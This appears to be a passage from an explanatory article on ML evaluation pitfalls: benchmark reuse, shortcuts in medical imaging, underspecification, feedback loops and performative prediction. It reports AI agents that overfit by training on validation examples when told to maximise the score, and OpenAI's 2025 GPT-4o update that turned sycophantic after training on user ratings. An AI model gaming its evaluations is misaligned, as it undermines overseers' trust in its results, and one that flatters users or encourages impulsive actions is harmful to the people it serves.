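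Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was then over 10% better on validation data than on fresh data (in relative terms, so 88% accuracy is 10% better than 80%). But these agents could also open the validation examples, and they trained their models on them. Some of the validation sets were also much smaller. The CIFAR-10 set had 200 images instead of 5,000, and 10% of its labels were deliberately wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about agents with access to the answers than about repeated testing. It does suggest a check for overfitting, because prompts of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38 cases and in only six of the other 64.

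The main weakness is that Claude may already have known about these datasets. Researchers have been publishing what works on CIFAR-10 for years, and a prompt can be short because the model has learned the rest in training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised validation data would bypass their limits, but reply that the explorers improved gradually and that very short prompts failed. The small gaps between scores on validation and fresh data are weaker evidence on this point. For CIFAR-10, both sets are halves of the same public test set, so knowing which methods do well on it would raise both scores. Testing on a dataset newer than the model would settle whether prior knowledge helped.

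### Benchmarks with many scores

These explanations mostly concern benchmarks with a single score. Benchmarks for language models often report results on many tasks, and users weight the tasks differently, so there are many ways to be the best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that having many ways to be the best weakens the Ladder's protection. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

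They also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two existing models answered each question. After thousands of submissions, the attacker kept the rules that looked promising on the leaderboard and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only new records for the average score, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it published the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the figures were 1% and 99%.

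Requiring a larger improvement before publishing anything reduced the number of false winners, but a large enough margin also hides real progress. Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random combinations, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which published comparisons guided later models and retest those models on fresh data.

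## Can a model score well for the wrong reasons even when the data were split correctly?

Even with a clean split and a test set used only once, a model can score well by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no stable connection with it. The word "george" in the *Spambase* e-mails is an example. A random split can't expose a shortcut, because the same pattern appears in both the training and test sets. A grouped or temporal split helps only if the pattern differs between groups or over time. If all the non-spam e-mails came from one company, grouping them by sender would still leave the company's name in both sets.

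### The word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier of Christian and atheist newsgroup posts that relied on "Posting" and "Host", words from a header line that names the sender's computer. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier could therefore label almost all of those posts correctly without using any words written about religion.

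Ribeiro and colleagues downloaded 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier outside its original dataset. They also trained a second classifier after deleting by hand many of the words that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get half of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little of use outside the newsgroups. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would still have picked it, because it scored 5.4 points higher. Deleting the headers alone would not have solved the problem, because the classifier also used the names of frequent posters.

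Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop from 94.0% to 57.3%, because web pages differ from posts in other ways too, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points. The reversed ranking is stronger evidence of shortcuts, since the change from posts to web pages was the same for both classifiers.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept each patient's images on one side of the split. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

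Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. This works because in about three quarters of the possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick one was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH.

The network could easily have picked up this clue. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the institution, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network didn't need the token to tell where an image came from. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its origin with at least 95% certainty.

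Knowing which institution patients came from doesn't help rank them within that institution. When each institution was considered separately, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than these, so the network hadn't got worse in a new place. The figure of 0.931 was too high an estimate of how well it could tell sick patients from healthy ones at any of the institutions.

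Zech and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the difference in pneumonia rates inflated the score. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
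| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the institution became more predictive of the diagnosis. The scores in Indiana seem to have fallen at the same time, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the error bars overlap.

Using data from one hospital doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

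### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays in which all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Every systematic difference between the collections then predicts the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors this way, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The detectors did well on held-out patients from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

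DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original models when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

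They then swapped the markers for left and right between a COVID-positive X-ray and a COVID-negative one. The detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. A medically meaningless detail can therefore outweigh everything else in the image, though one pair can't show how often this happens.

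Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast, in four sets of COVID-19 X-rays. Both were present in COVIDx, a public set assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the three sets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or the patient's position.

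### Where leakage ends and shortcuts begin

Researchers define leakage differently. Ribeiro and colleagues count a patient ID that reveals the label as leakage, but they treat the newsgroup headers as a distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan's broader definition would include both, because it covers spurious relationships that arise from data collection.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around spots they considered cancerous. The paper calls the ink a spurious feature, but one could just as well call it leakage, because the ink records a doctor's diagnosis, which the model won't have when it is supposed to help make that diagnosis.

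Whether a clue is a leak depends on how it became connected with the label. The ink is a leak because it was there as a result of somebody already suspecting the answer. The COVID-19 markers are similar, since X-rays were put in the positive collection because the patients had COVID-19. Rosset and colleagues made the same argument about the patient IDs in the breast cancer contest. But patients were at Mount Sinai for many reasons, and the hospital is known before any diagnosis. A rule that excludes information recorded after the outcome would remove the ink but not the hospital, so checks for leakage can miss shortcuts like the hospital.

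### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model may or may not use a shortcut that exists in its data. If every atheist post contained both a particular header and the word "atheist", a classifier could use either and get the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The model the developer gets may depend on the random seed.

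In an underspecified problem, a better model with the same held-out score exists, but we can't identify it from the held-out data. The ink example is different because using the shortcut improves the held-out score, so good training leads to the same fault every time.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly with different seeds and put the copies through stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, and ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict which copies would do better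 on the pixelated images.

Still, all the copies did badly on pixelated images. The average drop of 56 points is much larger than the differences between seeds, so choosing a better seed would do little to fix this. On brighter images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

The seed made a larger difference to gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. For every version, the correlation between its ratings and human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, each version rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had therefore absorbed the stereotypes much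 more strongly than others, although their ordinary scores were nearly the same.

The medical evidence is weaker. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten versions of a skin model varied more than chance would explain on one of four skin types (p = 0.03), but one such result in four comparisons is weak evidence.

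### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Despite these cases, held-out accuracy does give some information about accuracy on other data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar data, meaning held-out data from the same source as its training data, and on shifted data. They rescaled the two accuracies and fitted a straight line to them. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

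| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, similar procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, similar procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

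The satellite result is especially useful because buildings and landscapes change over the years and nobody designed the shift to be easy. When Miller and colleagues varied training set size, training length and model settings, the line stayed the same on several datasets. However, as on Recht and colleagues' new test sets, the models often lost accuracy even though they largely kept their order.

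Images of breast tissue were an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data had accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Making large random changes to the training images reduced the variation between models but did not eliminate it.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues are compatible with this. Miller's models ranged from simple classical methods to the best neural networks, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy. A trend across a wide range of accuracies is weak evidence about the order of models within a tenth of a point of each other. The newsgroup classifiers didn't follow the trend for a different reason. Somebody had deliberately removed shortcuts from one of them, whereas most of the models that Miller and colleagues compared were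 trained on the same data in ordinary ways and probably shared many of their shortcuts.

### When the relation reverses

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the object shown, and corrupted labels at random with a probability of one half. Among networks that had memorised all their training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on the shifted test.

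The shortcut alone did not cause the reversal. The usual positive relation held when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the mechanism with a linear model, which adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Relevant features can't account for wrong labels, so a model that memorises those labels has to put weight on irrelevant features. Suppose the relevant features add 5 to the total for a typical positive case, and each of 1,000 irrelevant features has a weight of 0.01. In data like the training data, the irrelevant features vary randomly around zero and nearly cancel out. If a shift moves each of them by one unit in the harmful direction, together they subtract 10, so the total falls to about −5 and the answer becomes wrong. With 100 irrelevant features, the same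 shift would subtract only 1, and the answer would still be correct.

The formal result is that, under such a shift, the probability that the model gets wrong a case it used to get right is at least 1 − e^(−Γ). Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses and with the smallest weight on any of them. The proof assumes that the shift tends to push against the model's weights and that the model's totals are not too far from zero.

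More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In a simulation with a linear model, adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. The experiments show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common, since real datasets rarely have half their labels corrupted.

Shortcuts also make the drop harder to predict. Developers often have no labels for new data, so researchers have devised methods that estimate a model's performance on such data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail when the data contain subgroups with strong spurious correlations. For subgroups without such correlations, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

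### Shortcuts in newer models

A high average can hide a subgroup in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Waterbirds, a common test for this, is a set of bird photographs in which researchers placed most water birds on water backgrounds and most land birds on land. A model trained in the ordinary way does well on average, but *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports an accuracy of 57.3% for the worst combination of bird and background.

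A model handles typical pictures by one shared rule, such as relying on the background, but has to memorise each exception. Disturbing the pictures therefore changes its answers far more often on the exceptions than on typical pictures. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data, which raised accuracy in the worst-performing group to 80.8%. Training with the true groups labelled in advance reached 85.8%.

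Models that combine images and text have their own shortcuts. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that connect a noun, colour or shape in a question directly with a likely answer and ignore how the objects are arranged. According to *PragMatch* (2026), a 2025 study found that such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even after the researchers removed the diagrams. Making the models larger does not seem to be enough, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which audited 194 models by their performance on the worst group.

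Robots can make similar mistakes. Recording demonstrations for them is expensive, so a task may always appear with the same background or camera angle, and the robot may respond to that instead of its instructions. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that the strength of this visual shortcut depends on the vision-language model inside the robot's controller. The shortcut affected the early layers of the network in every controller they studied, but some controllers used the instructions to correct it better in later layers. A training method that discourages the shortcut improved performance in unfamiliar settings and often removed the shortcut completely.

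### Do the reasons matter if the predictions are right?

Some shortcuts work at any hospital, so a model that relies on them could pass a test at a new one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then miss patients who have just arrived and have no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex, a detector could use the patient's sex to get some of its answers right, but that would add nothing to what the doctor already knows. DeGrave and colleagues did not show that their detectors did this.

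The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

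A held-out test can't reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in the test set received intensive care too. A test at another hospital would probably give the same result if doctors there treated asthmatics the same way. Correcting the rule might even lower the score, as cleaning the newsgroup classifier did.

Whether the rule is wrong depends on its use. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) considers such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and for that purpose asthma indicates a lower risk.

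Knowing a model's reasons can reveal a fault that no acceptable test would. The asthma error could be described as poor accuracy under distribution shift, since the model would fail on asthmatics who don't get intensive care, and a test on such patients would in principle reveal it. But a hospital can't send asthmatics home to find out how many die, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

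The project's researchers decided against using their neural networks on patients, although on one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see. This could have happened if, for instance, pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

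Giving up that much accuracy also puts patients at risk, because the less accurate model will misjudge more of them. But a readable model isn't always less accurate. On another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and suspiciously low risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

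## What happens when a model influences the data it is later judged on?

The asthmatics in the pneumonia data did well because of how doctors had treated them. Once a hospital uses a model to choose treatments, the model affects who survives, and the results become data for testing and retraining it. This feedback loop can make a harmful model look accurate or a helpful one look inaccurate. A held-out test before release can't detect this, because nobody has acted on the predictions yet.

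### Direct and hidden loops

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) described direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Suppose an online shop shows each visitor the ten products that its model ranks highest. Visitors can click only on those ten, so the next model's training data won't show whether they would have liked the eleventh. Lenders have the same problem. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that a lender's later data may include only the loans it approved. If its model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, that data won't show that they would have repaid.

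In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If the product system improves, visitors click on different reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks and changes. This changes which products people click on. The two systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock market model changes what that firm buys, which can affect how another firm's model trades. Within a company, a hidden loop can start when one team quietly uses another team's predictions as an input.

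Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as may happen when developers rarely update a model. If the shop retrains its model every January and July, a change made in January affects clicks all spring, but those clicks reach the next model only in July. By then the season, prices and stock have also changed, and any of them could explain a difference in sales. The paper gives no measurements of how common or how large these effects are.

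### Patrols that follow their own records

The mathematics of a direct loop is clearest in a model of predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the following happens:

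1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to each district's crime. A district with more records gets more patrols, and only patrols produce new records.

If both districts have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols, but the urn does not tend towards that split. When it starts with one ball of each colour, A's share of the patrols eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 100%, and every value is equally likely. When it starts with many balls, the original split persists. In the study's data, the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would still get about 62% of the patrols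 indefinitely, give or take three percentage points.

Now suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn has equally many balls of each colour, each day there is a 5% chance of adding a red ball for A and a 5.5% chance of adding a black ball for B. B therefore gets 52.4% of the new balls, which is its correct share. But once B has 52.4% of all the balls, it also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and its share of the new balls rises to 54.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the balls already in the urn, so in the long run it gets all the patrols.

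B's share of the patrols can grow extremely slowly when the rates are this close. Starting from equal records, B's total would have to grow about 86-fold before B got 60% of the patrols, and about 31 billion-fold before it got 90%. Larger differences in crime speed this up, and so does discarding old records. PredPol, which several American cities used, learned only from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They took crime rates from estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts. Based on those rates, the first district should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in 1,000-day simulations it ended up with practically all of them.

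Testing the software on held-out crime records would not reveal the problem. When every patrol goes to B, officers discover crimes only in B, so a model that always predicts B is right about every discovered crime in the test set.

The proposed correction is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the software. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and the police make 1,000 patrols. The 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes, of which 9 remain, and the 100 in B find 10, of which 9 also remain. If B's rate were 11%, the expected numbers would be 9 and 9.9, again the correct ratio. Giving each record a smaller weight the more often police patrol its district would have the same effect without discarding data.

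The correction changes only the inputs, so a police force could use it with software whose workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The split of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but with it the split fluctuated around the correct value, though still with a lot of noise.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the urn model's equations give the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. This result assumes that reports and discoveries both match the true crime rate in every district, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If officers record minor offences more readily in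 one district than in another, the correction does not remove that bias.

Evidence from real policing is harder to interpret. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A runaway feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could biased police records that predate the software.

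### When a harmful model becomes more accurate

Feedback loops in policing distort the records of crime, but in medicine they can change the outcome itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those a model expects to live longest. The model uses the speed of tumour growth, since patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

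Suppose the model flags 50 of 100 patients as high-risk. At first the centre treats everyone, and 60% of the flagged patients and 80% of the others survive. When the centre stops treating the flagged patients, only 20% of them survive.

| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 50 flagged patients | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths among the 50 others | 10 | 10 |
| AUC for predicting death | 0.62 | 0.80 |

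Twenty more people have died, yet the AUC rises because the flag now separates those who died from those who survived more clearly. At first, the model flagged 67% of those who died and 43% of those who survived. Afterwards, the figures are 80% and 20%.

Suppose that when a hospital treated nobody, 40 patients flagged by its model died, along with 10 others. The hospital then starts treating the flagged patients, and only 20 of them die. The model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.62, so judging the model by AUC could lead the hospital to withdraw it just after it saved 20 lives.

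Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| Earlier policy | Who gets treatment now | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

This table holds only in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In numerical experiments in that setting, the harmful cases occurred with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

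Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% risk of death, 40% die. In the example, a model calibrated on the original data gives the flagged patients a 40% risk. After the change in treatment, 80% of them die, so the model would fail this check. It would also fail at the hospital that saved 20 lives, because fewer patients died there than the model predicted.

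A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes. For every group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. So if a follow-up study finds that a model is still well calibrated, the model has not improved treatment decisions, even though the finding sounds ideal.

Retraining can also hide the harm. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new patients, the model will predict a risk of 80% for flagged patients and 20% for the others. It will then be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80, and will flag the same people as before. The model could pass every routine accuracy test while the centre continues to lose 20 more patients in every 100 than it did at the start.

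### What retraining settles on

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The retrained cancer model has reached what the paper calls a stable point, because retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model again. The paper judges a model by its performative risk, its average error on the data that result from using it. An ordinary held-out score instead measures the error on data from before the model's release.

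The coin-tossing example also works for loans. Suppose one group of borrowers has a 70% chance of default at a standard interest rate, and another has a 30% chance. The bank charges borrowers more when it predicts a higher risk of default. Each percentage point it predicts above 50% raises the actual risk by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

The first model correctly estimates a 70% default rate for the riskier group. The bank raises their interest rate, and 75% of them default. When the bank retrains the model, it predicts 75%, and the default rate rises to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 76.7%. The model's prediction is then accurate, but partly because the bank acted on its earlier predictions.

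This stable model has an average squared error of 0.179 over the two groups, but another model could have a lower error. A model that predicted default rates of 90% and 10% would have an error of 0.170, even though the actual rates would be 80% and 20%. Its exaggerated predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The lower error is not necessarily good for the borrowers, since more of the riskier group default.

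#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss (the error that training minimises), and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each change in the model is at most εβ/γ times as large as the previous one. If this factor is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero. In the loan example, each change is a quarter the size of the one before.

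If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, if a traffic app's users all avoid a road when the app predicts a jam and all take it when the app predicts none, each prediction turns out to be wrong, and retraining switches back and forth between the two. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that both fully retraining a model and updating it in small steps can diverge when the factor is above 1.

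#### A stable model can be the worst one

Even when retraining converges, it may converge on the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an artificial example in which the model is a single number θ. Using the model produces a data value z = 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. A model with θ = 1 produces z = 0.75 and has a loss of −0.25.

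For z = 0.75, the best choice is θ = 0.75. This new model has a loss of −0.28 on the existing data, so a held-out test shows an improvement. But after its release, z falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14, which is worse than before. In every further round, the new model again scores better on the test and does worse in use. The process ends at θ = 0 with a loss of 0, the highest loss of any model.

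Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models are close to optimal ones under certain conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that "close" can cover the whole range of possible models. They recommend estimating how the data respond to different models and using that estimate to choose one. The bank would need to estimate how much a higher interest rate raises the risk of default, which it can't learn from a single round of lending at fixed rates.

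#### A more hopeful result from 2026

These convergence results mostly apply when the model's influence is weak. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can also work when the influence is strong, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a video's clicks depend 90% on how the site ranks it and 10% on its quality. Two videos have qualities of 2 and 1, but the first model gives them scores of 1 and 3. After each round of retraining, the new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the quality. The better video moves ahead after 11 rounds, and the scores slowly approach the videos' qualities, 2 and 1.

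If the influence is even stronger, so that each round multiplies the old score by 1.5 before adding the quality, the scores grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by penalising large scores in training or by rescaling all scores to the same overall size after each round. The ranking then approaches the true order of quality, although the scores may still be wrong.

The proof needs conditions that real websites may not meet. It assumes unlimited data in which every kind of item keeps appearing. If the site's ranking influences viewers more for some videos than for others, even the final order can be wrong. Hardt's assumptions also help to explain the urn model. When the police use only the crimes they discover, no record is independent of the patrols, and one district ends up with all of them. Adding reports from residents, which are independent of the patrols, gave the right district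 more patrols, though its share was somewhat too large.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on text written by their predecessors. If each new training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers also keep all the old text, halving the remaining difference takes about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already completed. These calculations assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so they don't show how quickly real language models would approach human text.

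### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

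The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings can favor sycophancy. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The feedback loop is direct because users rate the model's answers and those ratings help train the next model.

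The tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of test questions and gave it to a small number of users to see how their reactions compared with reactions to the old version. These users seemed to like it, but their reactions had the same weakness as the new training signal, because people who enjoy flattery will also rate a flattering model highly. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

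Immediate ratings may also differ from what people want over a longer period. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The case is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading test of a model trained on it. It is weaker evidence about runaway feedback loops, because OpenAI withdrew the update before users' ratings of the new model could be used to train a successor. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, including using fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish how much each contributed.

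### Monitoring, randomisation and untouched cases

Monitoring is the easiest remedy to add to an existing system. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. At the cancer centre, the original model would predict 30 deaths per 100 patients, so 50 deaths would raise an alarm. In the policing example, the same check would raise no alarm, because the software predicts that all crime will be in B and officers discover crime only there. A limit on the model's actions would work better. For instance, the police could investigate whenever one district gets more than 80% of the patrols.

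However, you can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a hospital's data can change because its patients are getting older or because doctors act on the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatments and patients' outcomes rather than accuracy alone. Even then, deaths may rise or fall after a hospital introduces a model because the hospital changed something else that month.

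Randomisation provides data that the model did not select. If the online shop makes 10,000 recommendations a day and chooses 1% of them at random, it collects 1,000 random recommendations in ten days. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is enough to estimate the share that customers click to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The shop loses little by showing a few unsuitable products. A police force gives up more when it sends patrols to random districts, and a hospital can't ethically choose patients at random to go without a treatment it knows is effective.

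Bandit algorithms are designed to limit this drawback by balancing the option that seems best against options with less data. Sculley and colleagues consider them the correct solution in theory, but warn that they may not work with the very large number of options in many real systems.

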